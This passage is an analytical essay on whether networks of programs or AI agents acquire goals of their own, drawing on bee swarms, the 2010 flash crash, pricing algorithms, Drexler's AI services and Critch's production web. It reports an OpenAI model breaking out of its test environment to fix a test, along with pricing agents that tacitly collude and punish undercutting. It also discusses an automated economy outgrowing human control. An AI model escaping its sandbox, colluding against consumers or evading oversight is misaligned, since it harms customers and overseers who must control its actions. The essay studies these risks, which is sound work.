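Heylighen mainly objects that people who expect a higher mind to emerge from the network don't explain how or why it would. He suspects wishful thinking. Biology gives their idea little support, because evolution has only rarely combined separate organisms into a larger one. Such a combination needs some way to control free riders, which share the benefits but contribute nothing.

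Bostrom considers whether the Internet might wake up. The obvious objection, he says, is that engineers find machine intelligence hard to build even when they try, so it is incredible that it would arise by accident. He then offers a more plausible version. Over many years, people improve the Internet's search methods, data formats, software agents and the rules for how those agents interact. Eventually the network lacks only one ingredient, and when somebody adds it, the whole network rapidly becomes superintelligent. Bostrom calls this at least conceivable. He also observes that this version turns into a route he has already discussed, the deliberate development of artificial general intelligence.

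In Bostrom's version, engineers deliberately supply nearly all of the intelligence, but they are surprised by when the pieces start to work together. The connections matter because of the capabilities people have built into the systems they link. Events since 2014 have favoured building intelligence deliberately, since companies trained their most capable models on text from the Web and the Web itself did not become intelligent.

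In 1996 Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed methods that would let the Web learn by strengthening the links between pages each time readers followed them, much as connections between neurons strengthen when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire. If many readers went from page A to page B and then to page C, the Web would add a direct link from A to C. Over time, it would increasingly offer readers links to the pages they wanted. This proposal includes a mechanism for learning, which the argument from size lacks, but somebody has to write the rule that strengthens the links. The ordinary Web has just as many pages but no such rule, so it doesn't learn this way.

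### From intelligence to goals

An intelligent network might still have no goals, like a program that predicts protein structures, which answers difficult questions but pursues nothing. An account of what a goal consists of would help identify what else the network would need.

*The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) takes its account of goals from the control theorist William Powers. A system with a goal has a preferred state. It senses how far its situation is from that state, acts to reduce the difference, and senses again. The action also has to be large compared with the deviation, or outside disturbances will determine the outcome as much as the system does. For example, a person whose temperature drifts from about 36.5°C starts to sweat or shiver well before the drift becomes dangerous. This account requires less than the working definition of agency, since a thermostat meets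 it, but it shows that a large and intelligent network could still lack a preferred state, because size alone does not provide one.

An article reproduced on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog shows how easy it is to presuppose a preferred state without noticing. Heylighen speculates there that consciousness might turn the Internet into a self-aware network that constantly tries to get better at what it does and fills gaps in its own abilities. But "better" requires a standard, and a network that tries to meet a standard already has a goal. The speculation does not explain where the standard came from.

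*The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (Schneier, 2016) has the same gap. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares sensors to the Internet's eyes and ears, the devices that act on the world to its hands and feet, and the software in between to its brain. He concludes that we are building a robot the size of the world without realising it. The comparison is a useful security warning, because an attacker who controls the software can now move physical things. However, the parts have millions of owners who want different things, so the heating in one house doesn't turn on to help a factory in another country.

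A defender of the argument could point to markets, which Heylighen treats as control systems that nobody runs. When a product becomes scarce, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the price comes down. The preferred state is that supply matches demand. The way a market reaches that state can also change. If a government caps the price of bread and the shops run out, a black market often appears. This looks a good deal like agency, but it is people who want bread and people who want money who find the new way to trade. The market shows that connection can organise goals that already exist, but it doesn't show that connection can create one.

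Vinge's forecast has the same feature. His network includes its users, and he thought the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might reach superhuman intelligence before anything else did. His example is Usenet, an early discussion network whose "group mind" helped administrators keep their computers running, a goal everyone in the group already had.

### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

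Insect colonies are much better evidence for emergent agency than any of these comparisons. When a honeybee colony divides in spring, the old queen leaves with perhaps 10,000 workers. They cluster on a branch while they look for a new home. Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, report that a first-rate home has a volume of more than 20 litres and an entrance smaller than 30 square centimetres. The swarm usually finds one within a few days.

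The German zoologist Martin Lindauer discovered how bees in a swarm tell each other about possible homes. He knew that bees in a hive perform a "waggle dance" to tell others where to find food. According to Seeley and colleagues, he noticed bees dancing on the surface of a swarm outside his institute without carrying nectar or pollen, and suspected that they were advertising homes. Decades later, Seeley's team repeated his observations with video. They reported in American Scientist that they used small swarms of about 4,000 bees and labelled every bee so that they could trace each dance to the bee that performed it.

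First, a few hundred scouts leave the cluster and inspect holes in trees and buildings. A scout that finds a promising hole returns and dances. She walks a short straight line while waggling her body, circles back to the start, and repeats. The angle of the line gives the direction of the site, and how long she waggles gives its distance. The better the site, the more circuits she dances, and the more scouts go to look at it. Those that like it come back and dance too.

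Seeley and Visscher found that a scout makes several trips to her site but dances about 15 fewer circuits after each one, whatever the site's quality. If a scout from an excellent site starts with 90 circuits and a scout from a mediocre one starts with 45, the first will dance 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits before she stops, and the second will dance 45 + 30 + 15 = 90. A site that gets twice as much dancing at first therefore gets three and a half times as much in total. Scouts from poor sites also stop dancing without other scouts having to persuade them.

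Scouts also interrupt one another. A scout committed to one site may butt a bee that is dancing for another and give a short beep, known as a stop signal. A dancer that receives several of them gives up and becomes uncommitted again. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* uses a model of the whole process that treats the colony as if it were a single organism responding to a stimulus. For two sites, A and B, the share of bees committed to A changes at the rate

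γU + ρUA − αA − βAB,

where A and B are the shares committed to each site and U is the uncommitted share. The first term counts scouts that discover site A for themselves, and the second counts those that dancers recruit. The third counts scouts that lose interest, and the last counts those that stop signals from B's supporters silence.

The last term prevents deadlock. Suppose the sites are equally good, but by luck A has 20% of the bees and B has 10%. If β is 1, stop signals remove supporters from both sites at the same rate, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. That is a tenth of A's supporters but a fifth of B's. A small lead therefore grows, and the swarm settles on one site when it might otherwise have stayed split between the two.

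The decision happens at the new site, not in the cluster, as scouts respond to how many others are there. Once the number reaches a quorum of around 20 or 30 bees at once, they return to the swarm and make a high-pitched piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles to about 35°C. Scouts can start piping while a few bees are still dancing for other sites, so the swarm doesn't need unanimity. The swarm then takes off, and the scouts that know the way guide it by flying fast through it in the right direction.

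No bee in a swarm compares all the possible nest sites. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* notes that most bees never visit any site and most of those that do visit only one, yet swarms consistently agree on the best. In a direct test reported in 2001, Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered five swarms, one at a time, a choice between one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes on an island with few natural cavities. Four of the five swarms chose the larger box, compared with about one expected by chance.

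*Temnothorax* ants solve the same problem in a different way. According to *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, a scout leads one nestmate at a time to a candidate site, and waits longer before recruiting if the site is poor. Once enough scouts are recruiting for one site, they switch from leading nestmates to carrying them, which is faster.

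An observer can predict a great deal by supposing that the swarm wants a large cavity with a small entrance. The colony also responds when its actions stop working. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* describes how foragers that are attacked at a food source, or find conditions there worsening, return and give stop signals to the bees dancing to advertise it. One signal rarely ends a dance, but many redirect the foragers. So on the working definition, a bee colony has a fair degree of agency, though no bee is in charge.

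### What selection on whole groups requires

The colony's success doesn't show that connection alone produces goals. Ten thousand houseflies crowded onto a branch would have as many neighbours as the bees do, but they would not choose a home. Bees choose one because they follow rules that natural selection shaped. A swarm that moves into a small cavity can't store enough honey for the winter, and in the 1970s Seeley found that only about a quarter of new wild colonies near Ithaca, New York, survived their first year. Colonies whose scouts danced too long for poor sites, or settled for too small a quorum, would have died out more often without passing on their rules.

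Resemblance to a brain supports this explanation. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* reports that interactions between animals in groups look very similar to those between neurons in brain circuits. Stop signals do the same job as mutual inhibition between neurons. So a few hundred scouts can do something brain-like because evolution arranged their interactions in a useful way.

Selection can act on whole groups only if the groups differ, their differences affect how well they survive or reproduce, and new groups resemble the ones they came from. Honeybee colonies meet these conditions, since a colony reproduces by dividing and its daughter colonies inherit its genes. Selection between groups must also outweigh selection within them, which usually favours free riders.

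For example, two groups have ten members each, and every member is either a helper or a free rider. Each member has 1 offspring plus 5 times the share of helpers in its group, but helping reduces a helper's own total by one.

| | Helpers before | Offspring of each helper | Offspring of each free rider | Helpers among the offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 of 10 | 4 | 5 | 32 of 42 (76%) |
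| Group 2 | 2 of 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Both | 10 of 20 (50%) | | | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The share of helpers falls in each group, from 80% to 76% and from 20% to 11%. Across both groups combined, however, it rises from 50% to 57%, because the group with more helpers has many more offspring. If the same twenty individuals formed two identical groups, with five helpers in each, the share of helpers would fall to 42%. Selection between groups requires the groups to differ. It also requires new groups to keep forming, because otherwise free riders would eventually take over each one.

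Honeybees avoid most of this trouble. Workers seldom lay eggs, so a scout passes on her genes mainly by helping the queen's colony to thrive. Heylighen considers shared genes sufficient to explain insect societies. He also notes that biologists have begun to take selection between groups more seriously again, partly because behaviour that helps the group doesn't always harm the individual much. Biologists have long disputed whether these are rival explanations or equivalent ways of making the same calculation. Either way, selection favoured the bees' rules because of what the colony achieved with them.

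Nothing similar has happened to the Internet as a whole. There is only one Internet, so there is no population for evolution to select from. The global society that Heylighen describes has the same problem. He suggests that Britain's former colonies were in a sense its offspring, but admits that societies rarely reproduce. He prefers a cultural mechanism, in which members of a group pressure one another to follow its rules, and groups with more cooperative rules do better than others. This could explain cooperation within and between competing societies, but it works less well for a single worldwide society, which would have no competitors.

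### The crash of 6 May 2010

Markets can also move sharply without pursuing a goal. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission later reconstructed the events minute by minute.

At 2:32 in the afternoon, with prices already falling on worries about European debt, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts at first. These programs aim to avoid holding many contracts for long, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. The price dropped 3% in those four minutes.

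The trading programs then began to pass contracts rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. By then hardly any buyers were left, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. Individual shares took a little longer to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had gone through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier value. Some were at a penny or less and others at $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. Most prices had recovered by 3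 p.m. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over fake orders he had placed that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

Hammond and colleagues cite research on the crash as evidence that errors which are tolerable in isolation may compound in a network of agents. This is a fair lesson, and the crash resembles the kettle loop in this respect. But the market fails the test of agency. If it had been trying to push prices down, a five-second pause would have been a minor obstacle, and we would expect it to have found another way to lower them. Instead, prices rose, even though the fund's program went on selling for several more minutes. The recovery doesn't show that the market had a goal of restoring its old prices either. Buyers who saw cheap shares bought them, much as gravity returns Bedau's marble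 to the bottom of its bowl.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues compared the high-speed traders' behaviour that afternoon with the three days before and found that their pattern of trading stayed the same as prices fell. This is close to the case of fixed parts that Proposition 16 covers. The programs kept reacting to the market in the same way, but their combined reactions produced a result that none of their owners wanted.

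### Pricing programs that punish undercutting

Learning programs that set prices are a harder case, because the system as a whole seems to have a goal and defends it. In the classic demonstration, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92.

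Each firm used a Q-learning program. In every round, the program received both prices from the previous round and picked one of 15 possible prices for the new round. It picked prices at random at first and gradually relied more on its estimates of what each one earned. The researchers gave the programs no instructions about cooperation and no way to communicate except through prices. They ran each version of the market 1,000 times, and it usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds before the programs' behavior stabilized.

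Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly. In most versions the programs reached between 70% and 90%. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices could come from poor learning, so the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, then let both set their own prices again. The other program responded by cutting its own price, which usually made undercutting unprofitable, and over the next several rounds both prices rose back to their old level. Prices were also lower when the researchers gave future profit less weight in the programs' learning, as economic theory predicts, because the threat of later punishment then deters undercutting less.

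Other economists doubt that such programs would do the same in real markets. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed in 2022 that the result depends on how the program learns. When it also updated its estimates for prices it had not chosen, by working out what they would have earned, prices fell close to the competitive level. Some of the apparent collusion may therefore be a side effect of crude learning, like the cooperation Krueger and colleagues saw when Q-learning mixed up the rewards from two rounds, though the punishment is harder to explain this way.

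Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices, and they could not see what the programs had learned.

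Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 into a similar market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent read its instructions, the recent prices and profits, and its own earlier notes on plans and insights. The instructions asked it to maximise long-term profit and did not mention collusion, but prices still rose above the competitive level. Agents whose instructions stressed protecting profit charged much more than agents whose otherwise similar instructions reminded them that a lower price usually sells more goods. The agents that charged more also wrote more often in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war.

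Hammond and colleagues cite Calvano's experiment in support of the claim that groups of agents could develop dangerous goals or capabilities that none of their members has. The experiment does support the claim about capabilities, because one program can't keep the market price high if its rival undercuts it. The evidence for a new goal is weaker. After the forced price cut, a single agent setting both prices to maximize total profit would put them back up as soon as it could, since it would gain nothing from a price war against itself. The two programs took several rounds to raise their prices again because one was punishing the other, which makes sense only if each is protecting its own profit.

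A change in costs would be another test. If one firm's costs doubled, a single owner of both firms would move most of the sales to the cheaper one. Two separate programs would have no reason to do that unless the losing firm received a share of the gain. The more the pair behaved like a single owner, the stronger the case for treating it as one agent. As things stand, the programs' designers gave them the goal of making profit, and the programs have together found high prices as a way to achieve it. The difference should matter to a regulator, because changing how either program learns would lower prices, whereas a cartel with a goal of its own would look for a way round the change.

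### What has to be added to connection

These cases suggest that a network is unlikely to pursue a goal unless its parts receive feedback from results, and unless that feedback concerns what the whole achieves. If a bee colony's scouts never went back to inspect their sites, they would keep recruiting for a tree that had flooded. On 6 May 2010, the trading programs responded to prices and their own holdings within seconds, but no program gained or lost according to whether the market as a whole worked. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, each firm's profit depended on both prices, so the programs could learn from a joint result.

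They also need a shared memory, or some other lasting trace that all of them can respond to. A pricing program that couldn't see the last round's prices couldn't detect or punish undercutting. The bees store their progress in the number of scouts committed to each site. Heylighen gives Wikipedia as a much larger example. Each editor sees what earlier editors left on the page and improves it, so millions of people who never meet can build one encyclopedia.

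Feedback and memory don't determine what goal the whole will pursue, so the goal has to come from something else. In insects, it came from selection on colonies. In the pricing experiments, the parts already had goals, as Wikipedia's editors do. A network might also develop a stable goal by chance, without selection or parts that already have goals. But most ways of connecting parts don't produce a stable goal, and without selection nothing preserves the rare arrangement that does.

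Even a network with all of these ingredients may not become one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues mention research in which AI agents that each acted rationally quickly used up a shared resource they needed, even though they had goals and the state of the resource affected them all. As with the advertising agents, it matters whether the members' interests and expectations lead them to act together.

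The kettle shop already has some feedback and a shared memory, since all four programs depend directly or indirectly on its sales records, but it has no source of goals. If the owner replaced the programs with language-model agents and told each one to raise the shop's profit, the agents would bring that goal into the system. They might then bring back the kettles in a way nobody had planned, if kettles made money.

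## Systems assembled from AI tools and services

The owner of the kettle shop might decide that agents are too much trouble and instead buy tools that each do one limited job and then stop. The shop could become very capable without any of its parts pursuing a goal. It is less clear that the shop as a whole would remain without goals.

### General ability without a general agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case for building AI this way. He proposes "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to the single general agent that many people expect AI research to end in, one that rewrites itself to become ever more intelligent. Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources. A translation service, for example, may draw on enormous knowledge of the world, but it uses that knowledge only to translate text. The whole collection becomes general because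 one of the services develops new ones. If a customer needs something that no existing service can do, the development service builds and tests one that can. AI could then speed up its own improvement without any system that modifies itself.

Drexler expects strong optimisation to keep services narrow, because engineers leave out whatever doesn't help with the task. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation program will contain nothing for planning a car's route. He says this holds only if the task has limits and the developers count the cost of computing power. Almost any ability would help a service whose task was to make as much money as possible.

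He also thinks that people wrongly expect software to resemble animals. An animal has to stay alive and learn from its own experience, but a program can start when somebody needs it and end when the job is done, and a self-driving car can learn from a whole fleet's experience. On this view, a drive to keep existing comes from evolution and doesn't automatically come with intelligence.

### Why a system of agents need not be an agent

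Drexler criticises an assumption often made in earlier writing on AI safety, that a system made of rational agents would act as one agent. He calls the case for it "extraordinarily weak". He starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. These conditions are so easy to meet that a program that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, since it has no second choice to contradict the first.

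Even if every service has a utility function, the system need not have one, because there is no canonical way to add the functions. The numbers in a utility function describe choices, and multiplying them all by ten leaves every choice the same. Suppose a pricing service gives plan A a utility of 1 and plan B a utility of 0, while a stock service gives A 0 and B 0.6. If we add the utilities, A wins by 1 to 0.6. If we first multiply the stock service's utilities by ten, B wins by 6 to 1, although both services behave exactly as before. Somebody has to pick the scale, and the services' behaviour doesn't determine which one is right. Voting avoids the problem of scale but can produce circular preferences, as it did for the three buying agents.

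Drexler gives two further reasons not to treat a set of AI services as a single agent. Services can work against each other to the customer's benefit, for example when one proposes a design and another looks for faults in it. Customers can also choose between competing services, and a single-agent model leaves out that choice.

These arguments show that a system of services doesn't have to be an agent, but they don't show that it can't become one. Drexler agrees, saying that people could combine services into any agent they liked, that no clear line separates agents from non-agents, and that researchers should watch for coupled services that accidentally develop risky agent-like behaviour.

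Lacking a utility function also protects less than it seems to, since many people have inconsistent preferences about most things and still pursue one ambition for decades. Customers' ability to choose between competitors depends on how they reach the services. Drexler expects a fully developed system to include a service that coordinates the others and gives customers a single, seamless point of access, and customers who deal only with that service have no competitor to consult.

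### The pressure to build agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that people will be content with tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate these two steps and leave the second to a person.

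Gwern's economic objection is that the person slows the process down. Suppose a program takes five seconds to make a decision and a manager takes five more to approve it. If better software cuts the program's time to a tenth of a second, the whole process still takes 5.1 seconds, only about twice as fast as before. Removing the manager would then make it about fifty times faster again, and this gain grows as the software gets faster. Human checks may also lose their value. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

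Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect and how long to think about a problem. An agent can always imitate a tool by only answering, so with enough experience it should do at least as well. Language models are partly evidence against this, since they get most of their knowledge from predicting text that people have already written. But the economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, observes that AI companies are making their systems agentic on purpose, because customers want it and it makes business sense.

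An agent that a company builds because its customers want one is designed, however, so commercial pressure alone doesn't produce emergent agency. Two of the arguments describe something closer to it. Gwern notes that Google Maps changes the traffic it describes, because many drivers follow its directions, and its next directions have to take account of the change. Nobody gave the program control of any cars, but it has a good deal of influence over where they go. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, considers a tool that is asked for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. A person would still have to accept the plan, but the proposal to build an agent would have come from the tool.

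### The service that plans for the others

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argues that Drexler faces a dilemma, because it is hard to ensure that powerful services are each safe, and hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo gives his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't split easily. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it while writing, and he doesn't see how separate services could have shared that work. Engineers could let the parts of a system learn their own roles, but the parts would then no longer be services that each do a known task. Ngo argues that if such parts still counted as services, each lobe of the human brain would count as one too.

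Ngo's other main point is that a service able to combine the others to carry out any new task would need a broad understanding of the world, skill at planning, and enough time to complete a complicated plan. If it had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that this service could itself consist of bounded services, which again raises the question of whether such systems can compete. They agree about one danger. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI suggests or on the way another carries it out. The remaining programs may then form one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler considers this threat more relevant than the others.

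Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, expected modular systems to arrive first and unified ones to replace them task by task as computing power and data grew. He pointed to image recognition and language processing, where single networks trained on the whole task had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts. Drexler answered that unified systems only seem simpler because their mechanism is hidden. He also doubted that skills as different as organic chemistry and ancient Greek inform each other much. Shah suspected that such skills seem separate because human minds are limited.

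Later developments support Shah on this point, because one language model can now help with both chemistry and Greek. In 2023 Drexler conceded that language models had undercut part of his argument and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable or safer than organised groups of task-focused ones. Ngo has also kept his position, saying in a comment reprinted in the blog Astral Codex Ten's *open thread 208* that he expects unified systems rather than modular ones.

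Shah defended Drexler's model with an example of two bounded services. One thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and the other carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Shah at first said that the pair would have no dangerous subgoals, such as deceiving people who might interfere. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why a plan for curing cancer couldn't contain those subgoals. Shah accepted the correction and said that they would belong to the plan instead of the service. This is still an advantage because people can read the plan, provided that someone actually reads it.

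Whether a planner and the service that follows its plan together form an agent depends on whether the planner receives reports on the results and revises the plan. With those revisions, the pair changes its actions when they fail, whereas a service given a single fixed plan will keep following it after it has stopped working.

### A predictor, a memory, some tools and a loop

In a smaller system, we can find the link that matters. Suppose a programmer at the kettle shop builds a language-model agent from the usual four parts: a language model, which predicts text; a file of notes, which serves as its memory; tools that check the stock, place an order or send an email; and a few lines of code that run them in a loop.

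The notes begin "Keep at least 20 kettles in stock". The stock tool reports 12, so the predictor produces an order for 8 from the usual supplier. The supplier has run out and refuses the order, and the loop adds the refusal to the predictor's input. Text that states a target and then records a failed attempt usually continues with another attempt, so the predictor produces an order to a different supplier. The table shows what would happen without each ingredient.

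| What is missing | What happens |
|---|---|
| The tools | The predictor writes a sensible order that nobody receives |
| The loop | One order fails and the program ends |
| The link that returns results | The program sends the same order again and again |
| The target in the notes | The predictor sees a refusal, but not what the order was for |
| Nothing | The program finds another supplier and stops at 20 kettles |

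The link that returns results lets these parts pursue a goal together, because without it no action can depend on what the last one achieved. But the link isn't enough by itself. If the programmer replaced the predictor with the rule "below 20, order from the usual supplier", the system would work like a thermostat, responding to the number of kettles in stock instead of the temperature. Suppose somebody accidentally swaps two tools, so that the command to order cancels an existing order. The rule would go on cancelling orders. A good predictor would detect from its input that every attempt to order reduced the expected delivery, and might email the supplier instead.

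This also shows that one of Drexler's reassurances holds only for fixed functions that aren't given a memory. He says that fixed functions, such as translation programs, can't negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose. The predictor is a fixed function too, since none of its internal numbers change while it works. But its input grows to include everything that has happened, so the system as a whole adapts.

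The agency here is designed, even though none of the four parts had it. The programmer chose the target and wrote the loop so that the system would keep the shop stocked. A clock is likewise designed to keep time, though none of its gears does so alone.

The first well-known programs of this kind, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, appeared in the spring of 2023. They put language models that OpenAI had trained mainly for conversation into a loop much like this one. They attracted a lot of attention but often repeated themselves or lost track of the task.

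Developers now use reinforcement learning to train the model itself on long tasks, in which it calls tools, reads error messages and earns a reward if the finished work passes a test. Common standards, such as the Model Context Protocol that Anthropic released in 2024, let an agent use many companies' tools without special code for each. When the input becomes too long, the software summarises the earlier work so the agent can continue. A lead agent can also start helper agents and give them instructions.

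As a result, some of the persistence that came from the loop in 2023 now comes from the model, because training favoured it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* reports that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. Nobody had written that step into a loop. The tools and error messages gave the model an opportunity, and its training had made it likely to use one. The agency of a current system is therefore partly designed and partly selected by training, and some tendency to keep trying might remain after an engineer removed the written target.

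### Loops that nobody reviewed

The same system can come together without anyone intending it. Suppose the shop uses a language model only to write a weekly report for the manager. The report's template opens with the question "How can we sell more kettles than last week?" In March, an employee who is tired of copying figures connects the sales records to the report program. In May, another employee lets the pricing program read the report and make small price changes recommended in it. Each link saves time, and each passes review because the first only reads data and the second allows only small changes.

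The links form a feedback loop in which the recommendations change sales, the sales appear in the next report, and the model suggests something different if its last idea failed. As a result, a question that somebody wrote for a human reader now functions as a target for the whole system.

Nobody meant the shop to pursue this target, so its agency is emergent. The goal could reasonably be called emergent too, since the report program only answers a question and the pricing program only follows recommendations, although the wording of the goal was already in the template. An engineer could find the loop by listing what each program reads and what it can change, then checking whether any path leads back to its start. The list should also include people. If the manager had always followed the report's advice, the loop would have existed from the beginning and run through the manager, just as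 the effects of Google Maps run through its drivers.

Drexler expects harmful interactions between services to be so routine that engineers will learn from experience how to avoid them. This seems right for faults that annoy somebody, but the report loop raises kettle sales, so it looks like a success and nobody has a reason to investigate. Miehling and colleagues also worry that a long series of automated decisions can create a large risk even if each decision carries a small one. Reviewing each link separately would miss this risk too.

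### Can interaction supply what the parts lack?

The predictor in the loop was already capable. Miehling and colleagues more boldly suggest that interaction could also produce abilities that the individual agents lack. They describe several mechanisms, mostly taken from research on people.

A child learns what "round" means through contact with the environment by more than one sense. A curved outline, a smooth surface and the movement of tracing a circle go together, and each sense can correct the others. An agent with text, images and tools might build more reliable concepts in the same way.

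A group of agents may also notice mistakes that a single agent would miss if the agents tell one another how sure they are. This works best if they make different mistakes. Three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time will reach a correct majority about 78% of the time. Three copies of one model that always make the same mistakes will still be right only 70% of the time, though their agreement will look like confirmation.

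We can use the kettle shop to test the most ambitious mechanism, which leads from prediction to knowledge of causes. Suppose the forecasting program learns that the shop sells 30 kettles a day when they are on the front page and 10 when they aren't. Its forecasts are accurate, but the difference between them exaggerates the effect of the front page, because the shop puts kettles there when they are already popular. If the program then puts kettles on the front page on random days, it might find that average sales are 22 with the front page and 18 without. Correcting each forecast by 8 shows that the front page adds 4 sales a day instead of 20. So a simple program can learn about causes by acting and correcting its errors. Prediction alone would not have been enough, since the old forecasts would have stayed accurate as long as the shop chose its front page in the usual way.

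A system can know more about causes without having a goal. But in the neuroscience theory that Miehling and colleagues use, a system can correct an error either by changing its prediction or by changing the world until the prediction comes true. If the shop expects to sell 30 kettles and sells 20, the forecasting program can lower its forecast, or the shop can cut the price until 30 kettles sell. If the shop always adjusted the price instead of the forecast, last month's average would become this month's target without anyone choosing it. Because one program makes the forecast and another sets the price, the goal would belong to the two together.

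An engineer could test whether the shop has a goal by blocking the price cuts. If the forecast fell to 20, the shop was only predicting. If the shop instead moved kettles to the front page and then began emailing customers, it would have a goal under the working definition. The mechanism can produce a goal, but only if something makes the forecast harder to change than the world. Miehling and colleagues say that none of their mechanisms is automatic, and that they know of no agentic system that explicitly uses the brain's supposed method of reducing errors.

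They also describe a simpler way for a group to gain autonomy. When one agent divides up a task and gives part of it to another, it sets the other agent's goal. They conclude that the pair has some freedom to set its own goals, though each member can choose only how to reach the goal it receives. A single agent that writes itself a list of steps does the same thing, so this is less of a change than it seems.

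Long chains are the practical concern, because the person's original instruction constrains each new subgoal less and less. For example, if the condition "don't contact customers" has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. Losing a condition this way makes a group less predictable but doesn't give it a new goal, because nothing pushes the errors in one direction.

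### General intelligence as a patchwork

Drexler imagined that bounded services would together match a general intelligence. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that AI may first reach a general, human-like range of ability through a group of specialised agents, none of which has that range alone. In their example of writing a financial report, one agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, another runs the analysis, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and combines the results.

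The argument for this patchwork is largely economic. The most capable general model is expensive to run, so it often makes sense to give routine work to a cheaper specialist. Common standards for messages and tools make specialists easier to combine. As more join, the network may reach general ability even if no single released model has it. Safety tests of individual models would not detect this. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to trade with one another inside controlled markets, with records that people can audit and reputations that agents can lose.

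In this proposal, the general ability would clearly belong to the whole system, but the system need not have a goal of its own. In the example, the person who asked for the report supplied the goal, and the coordinating agent passed it on in pieces. If that person cancels the request, the group has nothing left to pursue. A large market would serve thousands of customers at once, some of whom want opposite things, so no single goal would predict what the market does.

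A patchwork would come closer to having its own goal if the agents kept working together after the customer had left, for instance to protect an arrangement that brings them all business. Explaining that behavior would take something beyond cheap specialists and message standards, such as rewards that depend on the group's survival.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes an economy that seems to acquire a goal. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines that companies begin to use AI tools that advise managers. The tools work so well that they take over most of the managers' jobs. Companies that automate more can negotiate and produce faster, so they take business from those that automate less. In time, largely automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade mostly with one another, and together they can make nearly everything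 they need. Critch calls this network the "production web". Its human directors can no longer follow what it does or tell whether it serves them. It keeps growing and uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water, until people can't survive.

No company in the story intends the result. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that leads to the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. If one company refuses to automate, a competitor takes its customers, and if a government closes one factory, others expand to fill the orders. An observer who assumed that the web wanted to produce as much as possible would make many correct predictions.

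But an observer who assumed only that each firm wanted to grow would make the same predictions. As with the pricing programs, the test is whether the parts make sacrifices for the whole. If closing the less efficient firms would raise total production, a single agent in charge of the web would close them at once, but separate firms would resist. Critch's story gives no reason to expect such sacrifices, so it is better to attribute the goal of growth to the firms than to the web. Selection can't have given the web that goal either, because there is only one web, just as there is only one Internet.

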